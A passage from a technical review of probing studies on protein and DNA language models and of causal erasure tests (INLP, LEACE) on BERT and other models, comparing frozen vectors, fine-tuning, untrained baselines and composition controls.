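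Performance did improve with model size on location, melting temperature and one of the AAV splits. Li and colleagues discount this because untrained copies of the ESM-1 models also improved with size on two tasks, "in similar proportions". Their figures only weakly support that. From the smallest ESM-1 to the largest, the untrained copies gained at most 0.04 on location and 0.02 on melting temperature, while the pretrained models gained 0.06 and 0.10. Size alone may explain part of the improvement on location, but it explains little of that on melting temperature.

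Joeres and colleagues found a similar division between secondary structure and whole-protein tasks across the layers of newer models. Vieira and colleagues compared frozen vectors from ESM-style models of different sizes and found that larger models do not necessarily do better, possibly because they usually have longer vectors, on which a linear probe overfits more easily when there are few labels.

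### Larger heads and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also tried a head with learned-attention pooling and a small MLP on the CARP models. On the largest model, whose vectors have 1,280 coordinates, this head did worse than the linear head on six of seven tasks. The gap was widest when the training data contained only weak GB1 binders, with the linear head scoring 0.48 and the attention head 0.15.

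On the smallest CARP model, with 128 coordinates, the attention head predicted location (0.52 against 0.45) and melting temperature (0.51 against 0.45) better than the linear head did. Both tasks have thousands of diverse training proteins. The attention head helped here possibly because the small model leaves more for the head to compute, while the largest model already represents the property in a form that a linear head can read. The attention head may also have overfit on the largest model, where longer vectors give it more weights. It revealed no information in the largest model that the linear head had missed, except perhaps on one AAV split, where its scores varied widely between runs.

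Fine-tuning often outperformed both heads. Li and colleagues compared their linear probes with earlier results for the same models, which they describe as fully fine-tuned. For melting temperature, ESM-1b's score rose from 0.58 with the linear probe to 0.67 with fine-tuning. On AAV with single mutants for training, the largest CARP model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.73, but ESM-1b's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Fine-tuning hundreds of millions of weights on only 1,053 training sequences can evidently make predictions much worse.

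When fine-tuning improves performance, the frozen model may already have held the information in a form that a linear head could not read, or fine-tuning may have taught the model something new from the labels. The score alone is not enough to tell which. *PLMFit* compares frozen features with two methods that train a small set of added weights, using ESM-2, ProGen2 and ProteinBERT on seven protein-engineering tasks. Benchmarks like this are useful mainly for choosing a method, and the same ambiguity limits what they can show about encoding.

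### Probes on sparse features

All these probes look for properties that a researcher has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from the vectors alone, and researchers then look for what each feature means. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* gives the usual form:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec f + b.

Here x is a residue vector, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is an approximation of x computed from the features f. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping most features at zero. *MotifAE* converts the 1,280 coordinates of an ESM-2 vector into 40,960 features.

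*InterPLM* (2024) trained such autoencoders on ESM-2 and found features that match known biological annotations, as well as consistent patterns that match none. It used some of the features to fill in annotations missing from protein databases. When a single feature matches an annotation, a probe needs only that feature's activation and a threshold, and the feature was learned without labels. The property is therefore accessible in a very strong sense. Attributing it to pretraining would still require a comparison with an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of ESM-2, because some features, such as one for a single amino acid, could appear in both.

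Researchers can also train a linear probe on the features that an autoencoder learns. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, using autoencoders trained on ESM-2's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Some of the features that helped predict a protein's properties had no known function, and they propose that these features may point to biological mechanisms that nobody has described yet.

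A linear probe on sparse features is a nonlinear probe of the model, because the encoder that computes the features is a layer of nonlinear units. Together, the encoder and probe form an MLP with tens of thousands of hidden units. Only the output weights are trained on the labels, which limits what the probe can learn from them. But the probe has far more of these weights than an ordinary linear probe, so it is more likely to overfit small datasets.

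Picking the most predictive feature has a similar risk. If all 40,960 features were independent of a property and roughly normally distributed, the best one would still have a correlation of about 0.25 with it across 300 proteins. This figure is only a rough guide because real features overlap and are mostly zero. Still, a feature with no known function needs confirmation on new proteins before anyone treats it as a clue to a mechanism.

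The order of pooling and encoding matters too. *GOLF*, a study of mutations in the protein myocilin, averages ESM-2's residue vectors before passing them through a sparse autoencoder, then fits a ridge regression to the resulting features. Suppose that, before the ReLU, a feature has the value 5 at one residue and −1 at each of the other 299. Averaging first gives −0.98, which the ReLU turns into zero. Encoding each residue before averaging would keep a small positive value. *GOLF* also takes its labels from EVE, a model trained on related sequences, rather than from clinical diagnoses. Accurate predictions would therefore show that ESM-2's features contain some of the same evolutionary information as EVE, but not that they encode disease.

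Features found in a fine-tuned model may come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* fine-tuned an ESM model on the melting temperatures of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and then trained an autoencoder on the final layer's vectors for 100,000 sequences. The autoencoder received no temperatures, but according to the paper its features are still not independent of them, because fine-tuning had already changed the vectors. Training a second autoencoder on the model as it was before fine-tuning would help show which stage of training produced a feature that tracks stability.

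## What have probes found in DNA language models?

Probing has given weaker results for DNA language models than for protein models. Probes can often recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, from the frozen vectors. The vectors are much less useful for finding splice sites, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's RNA. On many tasks, a network trained on the raw DNA letters does at least as well. Some newer models clearly beat simple baselines, but few studies compare them with untrained copies of the same models.

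Most of this research concerns gene regulation. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. *DART-Eval* (Patel, Singhal and colleagues, 2024) puts protein-coding sequence at about 1.5% of the human genome and regulatory elements at 5% to 20%. A model pretrained on the whole genome is therefore trained mostly on DNA that is neither.

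### The same network on vectors and on raw DNA

Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) tested four frozen models in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*. Three were public: DNABERT2, HyenaDNA and a Nucleotide Transformer with 2.5 billion parameters. The fourth was GPN, a convolutional model that they pretrained on the human genome themselves. In their first task, the probe predicted how strongly a 230-letter piece of DNA drives gene activity. The labels came from lentiMPRA, an experiment that measured about 140,000 pieces in one human cell type and 226,000 in another.

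Of the three heads tested, ridge regression and an MLP with 512 and 256 hidden units each received one vector per sequence, either the CLS vector or the average of the token vectors. The third, a convolutional network, received the vectors of all tokens. The convolutional network did best, followed by the MLP and then ridge regression.

Tang and colleagues also trained the convolutional network on one-hot DNA, without any language model. It generally did better on one-hot DNA than on the language models' vectors, with GPN as the only exception. A larger network trained on one-hot DNA did best of all. These results weaken the earlier ranking as evidence that the models encode regulatory information that pooling destroys.

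The other tasks gave similar results. One-hot input did modestly better at predicting where ten transcription factors bind, and slightly better on average for ten RNA-binding proteins. It also beat most of the vectors at predicting which segments of a gene's RNA are kept in each of 56 tissues. Pretraining should help most when labels are scarce, so Tang and colleagues included a dataset on how well cells transcribe inserted DNA, which has only about 9,000 training sequences. Even there, only GPN did better than one-hot input, and only slightly.

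They then used the networks trained on lentiMPRA to predict how single-letter mutations change activity. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured effects. The values for HepG2 cells are averages over three regulatory elements, and those for K562 cells are for one element.

| Network and input | HepG2 | K562 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Nucleotide Transformer vectors | 0.185 | 0.198 |
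| Convolutional, GPN vectors | 0.332 | 0.437 |
| Convolutional, one-hot DNA | 0.324 | 0.365 |
| Larger network, one-hot DNA | 0.485 | 0.601 |
| Convolutional, Sei vectors | 0.579 | 0.701 |

Sei was trained on 21,907 laboratory datasets on how cells package DNA and which proteins bind to it, and is not a language model. Its high scores show that this head can benefit from frozen vectors that contain relevant features, although some of Sei's training data may overlap with the test sequences. Sei's vectors did worse than most of the language models' on the RNA splicing task, which is further from what Sei learned.

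### Where the motifs came from

A convolutional head can find motifs without a language model. Its first layer slides a window along the DNA, and each filter adds up weights for the letters in the window. A filter that gives a weight of 1 to G, A, T and A in four successive places scores 4 wherever GATA appears and at most 3 anywhere else. Later layers combine these matches. In the lentiMPRA task, the head has more than 1.5 million weights when its input is one-hot, and the smaller of the two datasets has nearly 98,000 training sequences, so the head can learn from the labels which motifs matter.

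The head's score on a model's vectors is therefore poor evidence that the model encodes motifs. If the vectors preserve only the letters, as a one-hot encoding does, the head can still learn the motifs itself. Tang and colleagues interpret their binding results this way.

An MLP predicted transcription-factor binding fairly well from the Nucleotide Transformer's CLS vector, which summarises the sequence. But in a control, an MLP given only the frequencies of the 16 possible pairs of neighbouring letters did about as well for nine of the ten factors. The exception was CTCF, a protein that helps organise DNA in many cell types. For proteins that bind RNA, the CLS vector was slightly better than the pair frequencies. The CLS vector therefore contained little information beyond composition that this MLP could use.

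These results don't prove that the head ignored features from pretraining when it had the vectors, since it could reach similar scores in different ways. The comparison may also favour raw letters, because the Nucleotide Transformer reads DNA in six-letter blocks. A 230-letter sequence becomes about 40 tokens, and a filter that spans seven tokens covers 42 letters instead of seven. Tang and colleagues searched only a small range of settings. They also split most of their datasets at random, and acknowledge that related sequences on both sides of the split may help a network that reads the full sequence.

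### Promoters and splice sites

Datta and colleagues compared probes on frozen models with fine-tuned models. They divided the probe's score by the fine-tuned model's score and called the result recovery. The table gives average recovery as a percentage. The last column covers the hardest splice task, in which the probe must distinguish donor and acceptor splice sites from each other and from other DNA.

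| Model | Promoters | Splice sites | Hardest splice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 98 | 60 | 55 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 95 | 80 | 70 |
| GENERATOR-v2 | 100 | 88 | 79 |
| Omni-DNA | 98 | 72 | 46 |

Many of the fine-tuned scores came from other reports, so differences in data handling or training could affect these percentages. The 60% figure for HyenaDNA is also doubtful because it includes a score of 0.475 on acceptor sites, while another table in the same paper lists 0.731 to 0.736 for the same model and task. Using the higher score would raise average recovery to about 69%, still far below the figure for promoters.

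Datta and colleagues ran a matched test on DNABERT-2, so their comparison does not rely on scores taken from other papers. They used the same data, mean pooling and MLP head in both conditions, and changed only whether the model was kept frozen or adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
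| Promoters, all | 94.78 | 97.15 |
| Promoters with a TATA box (a common promoter motif) | 93.38 | 95.96 |
| Splice sites, all | 49.57 | 95.27 |
| Enhancers | 59.52 | 54.10 |
| H3 (a histone, one of the proteins that package DNA) | 70.99 | 78.95 |

Recovery understates the contrast between promoters and splice sites because it includes the score that guessing would earn. If guessing scores about 50 on promoters and 33 on the three-way splice task, the frozen probe achieved 95% of the possible gain over guessing on promoters but only 26% on splice sites. The probe was four to ten times faster than fine-tuning and outperformed it on enhancers, perhaps because Datta and colleagues did not fully tune the LoRA settings.

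As with the protein models, the gain from fine-tuning does not show that frozen DNABERT-2 lacks the information. The frozen model might hold the signal from the splice site in only a few vectors, so that mean pooling dilutes it. Fine-tuning can spread the signal across many tokens so that it remains after averaging, which could explain why the fine-tuned model scored higher with the same pooling.

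The promoter result also does not show that pretraining helped, because Datta and colleagues did not test an untrained copy of the model or one-hot DNA. According to Patel and colleagues, regulatory DNA usually contains more G and C than the rest of the genome, so a classifier can do well using composition alone unless the negative examples have similar G and C content.

### What fragment counts leave out

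Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, measured how much models add to a composition baseline on 57 classification datasets. The baseline was the frequency of each of the 4,096 possible six-letter fragments in a sequence. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on these frequencies alone and then on the frequencies joined to a model's mean-pooled vector. This is close to conditional probing. The table shows how adding each model's vector changed the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

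| Model | Average change | Datasets improved, of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3, 650M parameters | +0.072 | 46 |
| Caduceus | +0.022 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | −0.016 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | −0.034 | 18 |
| Evo 2, 1B parameters | −0.075 | 8 |

The value can be negative even when a vector contains extra information, because each branch of a tree in the forest has only a random selection of the inputs available. Evo 2 adds 1,920 coordinates to the 4,096 frequencies, so its coordinates make up nearly a third of an average selection, and useful frequencies are available less often. A negative value shows only that this classifier did worse with the vectors added than with the frequencies alone.

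Civale and colleagues tested whether the vectors contain usable information about order by rearranging each sequence without changing any of its six-letter counts. They retrained a linear probe on the rearranged sequences, and the average MCC fell by 0.079 for NTv3, 0.030 for HyenaDNA and 0.013 for DNABERT-2. HyenaDNA's vectors therefore reflect some of the order too, even though on average they did no better than fragment counts.

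NTv3 on its own also beat the best of three fragment lengths on every splice-site dataset and 83% of the promoter datasets. Frozen DNA models therefore don't always do poorly on splice sites. But this comparison did not include an untrained NTv3, whose vectors would also depend on the order of the letters. Stretches of the genome in the benchmark's test sets may also overlap with those in its training sets.

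### Pooling, layers and heads

All these scores depend on the pooling method, which turns a model's token embeddings into a single vector for the probe. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks*, which supplied the 57 datasets, found that mean pooling consistently worked best across five models, but Civale and colleagues found exceptions. For DNABERT-2, the average MCC was 0.428 with mean pooling and 0.463 with the CLS vector, though the second figure covers only 54 datasets. For Evo 2, max pooling raised the average from 0.245 to 0.295. For NTv3, however, attention-based pooling lowered the average from 0.602 to 0.441. None of these changes altered their overall conclusions about the models.

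Datta and colleagues suspected that averaging all the token vectors diluted the signal from splice sites, so they changed the sequence one letter at a time and measured how much the probe's prediction moved. Averaging only the five token vectors with the largest norms made the predictions 1.24 times as sensitive as averaging all of them. But better pooling did not close the gap in accuracy. On the hardest splice task, HyenaDNA scored 0.5243 with its best pooling rule and 0.5240 with plain averaging.

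The choice of layer made little difference for the Nucleotide Transformer on this task. Its best layer, the 20th of 24, had an F1 score (which balances missed sites against false alarms) of 0.527, compared with about 0.52 for the last layer. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, though Datta and colleagues take it as a sign that some information becomes less accessible near the end of the network. Pooling probably mattered more, since an MLP on the CLS vector reached 0.687. Tang and colleagues also found only modest gains from using other layers of the Nucleotide Transformer.

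The best head varied from model to model. For seven representative tasks, Datta and colleagues report the combination of head and pooling with the best test score, the same criterion they used to choose pooling rules. An MLP was best on all seven tasks for HyenaDNA and on six for the Nucleotide Transformer, but logistic regression was best on four for Omni-DNA. In Civale and colleagues' data, switching from a random forest to a linear probe lowered the average MCC by 0.036 for HyenaDNA and 0.041 for DNABERT-2, but raised it by 0.023 for Caduceus. NTv3's lead over six-letter counts was largest with a linear probe (0.096), so a flexible head is unlikely to have produced it.

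### Frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch

Patel and colleagues compared all three approaches on the same data. Their probe was a convolutional network that took the last layer's vectors as input, and they fine-tuned with LoRA. The table shows the results for the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer alongside networks trained only on raw DNA. The first two rows give accuracy and the others give AUC.

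| Task | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Raw DNA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory element or shuffled copy | 0.819 | 0.920 | 0.846 |
| Cell type in which an element is active (five types) | 0.420 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| Accessible DNA or background, one cell type | 0.757 | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| Variants that affect accessibility, African dataset | 0.525 | 0.623 | 0.772 |
| Variants that affect accessibility, Yoruban dataset | 0.516 | 0.697 | 0.892 |

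Accessible DNA is packed loosely enough for proteins to reach it, which often indicates regulatory activity. The frozen probe performed worst in every row. Fine-tuning brought the model close to the raw-DNA network on cell types and accessibility, but not on variants.

The raw-DNA networks sometimes differed in size from the probe. In the first row, the network was like the probe with one more layer. In the other rows, it was ChromBPNet, a larger design that specialists use for this kind of data, or a close relative. On the cell-type task, Patel and colleagues also trained a smaller network similar to the probe, which reached an accuracy of 0.474. A probe on frozen HyenaDNA reached 0.587, so a network of about that size did better with HyenaDNA's vectors than with raw DNA. The probes on the other five models scored between 0.281 and 0.420.

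Patel and colleagues' variant results look worse than those of Datta and colleagues, whose frozen DNABERT-2 probe scored 0.73 on disease-causing variants, compared with 0.74 after fine-tuning. The two tests measure different things. Patel and colleagues trained their probes to predict accessibility, without using labelled variants, and then compared the predictions for the two versions of a sequence. Datta and colleagues trained their probe on labelled variants, and its input included the reference sequence's vector. If harmful variants are more common in some genes than in others, such a probe could score well by identifying the gene. Training it on the reference vector alone would show how much of the score comes from this.

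### Untrained copies and matched pairs

*Tokenization to Transfer* (Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven DNA models with randomly initialised copies on 52 tasks. The random copies did surprisingly well. Models that read single letters often matched or beat larger pretrained models that read longer tokens, and pretraining seemed to help mainly the models with longer tokens. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) cites an earlier version of this study for the finding that random copies can match or beat pretrained models on enhancers and histone marks.

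Most of these comparisons trained all the weights of both copies on the target task. They show that pretraining often improved the fine-tuned models too little to be worthwhile, but they do not show that a probe would do equally well on the two sets of frozen vectors, because fine-tuning can compensate for poor initial weights. The study also found that the pretrained models' embeddings changed little in response to variants with known clinical effects.

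In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) probed many more models in the same way, using logistic regression on mean-pooled vectors from 40 models across 100 tasks. They compared pretrained models only with one another, so their rankings do not show how much any model gained from pretraining. Larger models tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.57), but there were many exceptions. For example, MutBERT, with 86 million parameters, beat a model with 537 million by 0.110 MCC. With only about ten labelled examples, the best model changed in eight of the 13 task categories.

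*GENEB* includes pairs of models with similar sizes, the same type of architecture and the same kind of tokens, but different pretraining data. In two such pairs, models pretrained on a broad range of species scored 0.222 higher on splice sites than DNABERT-S, which was pretrained mainly on microbes. Bacteria rarely splice their RNA, so DNABERT-S probably had few splice sites to learn from. This is indirect evidence that pretraining can make splice sites more accessible, since the type of architecture alone cannot explain the difference. But both pairs include DNABERT-S, and something else about its training could be responsible.

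### Why DNA may be hard to learn from

Tang and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the data. Proteins from different species share structures and patterns, while motifs in human regulatory DNA are short, variable and scattered among letters that look random. A model can predict random letters only by memorising them. This may also explain why DNA models have been more useful for bacteria, yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis*, whose compact genomes contain less of this apparently random sequence.

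Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, measured how unpredictable DNA is for a language model. They trained 15 transformers of the same design, each with 90 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Five learned from English text, five from DNA in six-letter blocks, and five from DNA in tokens of varying length. For each hidden token, they measured how far the model's probabilities P were from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability:

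KL(P‖U) = log₂ 4096 − H(P) = 12 − H(P).

The text models averaged more than 10 of the 12 possible bits, which left less than 2 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among fewer than four equally likely tokens. The models with six-letter blocks averaged less than 1 bit, which left more than 11 bits, equivalent to a choice among more than 2,000 tokens. The models with tokens of varying length averaged about 3 bits, which left a choice among roughly 500.

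The DNA models also differed from one another more than the text models did. Rochkoulets and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbours of each token's initial vector and compared the lists between models that differed only in their random starting weights. The overlap was 0.54 for text and about 0.40 for DNA, where 1 means identical lists. They also estimated Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Most of it was in the transformer layers, which combine information from different tokens, in the text models, but in the embedding layer, which only looks up a vector for each token, in the DNA models. Rochkoulets and colleagues suggest that DNA models make little use of the relationships between tokens.

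This could help explain why *Tokenization to Transfer* found larger benefits from pretraining in models with longer tokens. With random weights, the blocks AAAAAA and AAAAAC have unrelated vectors, and pretraining can at least teach a model which blocks behave alike. A model that reads single letters has only four vectors to learn, so it has much less to gain from this.

The link from entropy to poor probe scores remains a hypothesis. Rochkoulets and colleagues did not test their models on any biological task, and they used only plant DNA. A model with high average uncertainty could also predict a minority of positions well, and those may be the ones that matter for regulation.

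### Evidence in favour of pretrained DNA models

Patel and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. They paired 2.3 million regulatory elements with shuffled copies that kept the frequency of every pair of letters. Without any training on labels, the six models assigned a higher likelihood to the real element in 75% to 97% of pairs. Caduceus did best, at 97%, but a probe trained on its frozen vectors ranked only 90% of pairs correctly. The likelihood comes from hiding each letter in turn and having the model predict it, so it draws on computation that a probe of a single pass through the model cannot access.

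Real elements contain many patterns that shuffling destroys, so this test does not show that the models recognise motifs. Patel and colleagues therefore inserted 1,443 known motifs, and shuffled versions of them, into artificial sequences. The models' likelihoods distinguished most of the real motifs from their shuffled versions. The distance that each insertion moved the average vector barely distinguished them, with accuracy between 40% and 60% for the vast majority of motifs. The models had learned something about these motifs in pretraining that the distance between average vectors did not capture. A trained probe might recover more of it, because it can use the direction of the change as well as its size.

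Evo 2 did badly in Civale and colleagues' comparison, but they tested only the last layer of its one-billion-parameter version. Other studies have found more in its vectors. Goodfire, for example, found the evolutionary tree in a middle layer. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026) passed frozen Evo 2 vectors into four frozen text models through a mapping that required no training. Scores were 16.7 to 26.1 points higher with real DNA than with shuffled DNA that kept the count of every five-letter fragment. Shuffled DNA did no better than a sham input, so the benefit depended on letter order that the fragment counts don't capture. Measuring how much of the benefit came from pretraining would require a comparison with an untrained Evo 2.

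The same study also tested trained MLPs as the link between Evo 2 and the text models. One of them, attached to a text model with 27 billion parameters, scored only 0.8 points higher on real DNA than on shuffled DNA. Supervised training can therefore produce an MLP that makes almost no use of the vectors it receives, and this can't be detected from the score on real DNA alone.

Cho, Kim and Kim, in *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, examined Evo 2 7B and a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer layer by layer. They used 8,008 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their links to disease, and measured how far each variant moved the vector at its position. In both models, the layer that best separated the variants on its own was not the one on which a classifier with access to all layers depended most. A layer's score on its own therefore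 does not show how much it adds to the other layers, even for a classifier that uses the same vectors.

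## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A good probe score does not show that the model uses the property. To find out whether it does, researchers have trained models on tasks where the property is useless. They have also changed models' vectors to see how the output changes. Most of this work is on text models, and some of the causal experiments also have a capacity problem.

### Encoding what the task does not need

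In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They also built versions of the task in which one grammatical property stayed constant. In one version, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary sentence pairs. An MLP probe with 200 hidden units then predicted the property from each network's sentence vectors.

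The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Constant, with random initial word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.8 |

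The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped the network. Much of its accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell sharply when the vectors started out random. The constant versions were not perfectly constant, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic parser whose labels matched those of the probing dataset only 88% to 89% of the time.

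An artificial task avoids that weakness. The task was to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect its presence well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller vectors, which have less room for irrelevant details. The c was part of the input, so the networks could encode it without learning anything, as long as they did not discard it.

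### Removing a property from the vectors

A more direct test is to remove the property from the model's representations. If a model relies on information about parts of speech to predict words, it should predict worse without that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this test on BERT using iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

They began by training a linear classifier, with weight matrix W, to predict the property from a vector h. They then removed from h everything that this classifier could read:

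h′ = h − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wh.

Multiplying h′ by W gives zero, so the classifier now returns the same scores for every word. A new classifier can usually still find the property in other directions, so they trained one on h′, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured the change in its accuracy.

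Removing hundreds of directions harms the model's performance no matter what those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Only harm greater than the control causes is evidence that the model uses the property. The next table gives the results for BERT's final layer, with the words visible in the input. Without any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%.

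| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
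| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information from BERT did not make it worse at predicting words. The probe was less accurate on dependency labels, yet removing them left BERT almost unable to predict words. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. The rank correlation between probe accuracy for a property and the word-prediction accuracy BERT loses when that property is removed is about −0.09.

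That conclusion depends on how one scores the probe. If we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from its score, the rank correlation with the loss rises to 0.77. Six properties are too few to settle the matter, and the number of removed directions differs greatly between them. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation, because a probe can read them, yet removing them had no effect.

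This result applies only to removing information after BERT's final layer. Only the word-prediction layer remains at that point, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. The task was also easy because the word to be predicted was in the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's pretraining, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

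### What linear erasure guarantees

INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors to erase dependency labels, and it is hard to attribute the damage from such a large cut to one property. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to make the smallest cut that works. For a property with two classes, let δ be the difference between the mean vectors of the classes, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. When Σ is invertible, their formula becomes

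r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

This moves each vector along δ just far enough to give both classes the same mean. With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions.

If every class has the same mean vector, a linear probe can do no better than a constant prediction under a convex loss such as cross-entropy. Convexity makes the probe's average loss on each class at least as high as its loss at that class's average score. Because the class means are equal, a linear probe gives every class the same average score, so a probe that ignores its input and always returns that score does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that the class means must be equal if no linear probe can beat a constant. Among all linear maps with a constant term that make the class means equal, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

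Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. The table shows word accuracy in per cent after each kind of removal.

| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
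| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that the model uses those two properties. With LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions. The estimated damage from removing dependency labels also fell from 85 points with INLP to 7 with LEACE, which suggests that most of the damage with INLP came from other information it removed.

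The guarantee has limits even for linear probes. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every residue outside a helix, while among helix residues it is 3 for a quarter and −1 for the rest. Both classes average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a logistic regression gives the coordinate zero weight. But labelling residues below −0.5 as helix classifies 87.5% of residues correctly if the classes are equally common. Ranking residues with the lowest values as most likely to be helix gives an AUC of 0.75. Accuracy and AUC are not convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUC.

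A nonlinear probe could classify every residue in the example by checking whether the coordinate is zero, much as Steier's boosted trees recovered composition after a linear removal. A model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may do the same. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so those layers had largely recovered the information. If an erasure has no effect, the model may still be using the property in nonlinear form. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear function from recovering a property without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

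"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" applied its erasure method at every layer in turn to make the erased information harder to recover, fitting each eraser to vectors that had already passed through the earlier erasers. Erasing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA-7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Pythia-6.9B's loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get by predicting tokens from their overall frequencies. Losing only knowledge of parts of speech should not make a model worse than that, so the erasure must have disrupted other computations as well.

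### Why removing one direction is not a test of need

Removing the direction that a probe found doesn't always remove the property from the vector, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy drops sharply if its later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second. In both cases y is still in the vector, so neither result shows whether the model needs it. Many studies still remove only the direction that a probe found, and conclude that the model does not need the property if its accuracy barely changes.

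Jiang tested this on small sequence models with 128-dimensional vectors. In one task, the model reported after each digit whether it had seen an odd number of 1s so far (parity). The other tasks were tracking how deeply brackets were nested and combining a series of permutations. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

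On parity and permutations, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, the models lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% when the same number of random directions was removed. The models therefore depended heavily on the readable information, although the single-direction test had suggested otherwise.

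The finding is less surprising than it looks from these numbers. The probe's target was the answer the model had to give, and most of the parity and permutation probes were on the last layer. A model can hardly give an answer that is missing from its last layer. Secondary structure in ESM-2 is a harder case, since the model outputs an amino acid and structure is at most a step towards predicting it.

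One exception was a run with a Mamba model trained on parity. After INLP had removed 23 directions from the model, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, close to chance, but the model still solved the task. It must have used the answer in a form that linear probes could not read.

Information was also harder to erase from larger pretrained models. After INLP removed 256 directions in tests on Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, linear probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Jiang recommends training a new probe after every removal, before interpreting any change in the model's output. As a control, a researcher can also remove random directions along which the vectors vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Ordinary random directions can be a weak control, because wide vectors may vary so little along them that removing them does almost no harm.

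### Directions that change behaviour where decoders fail

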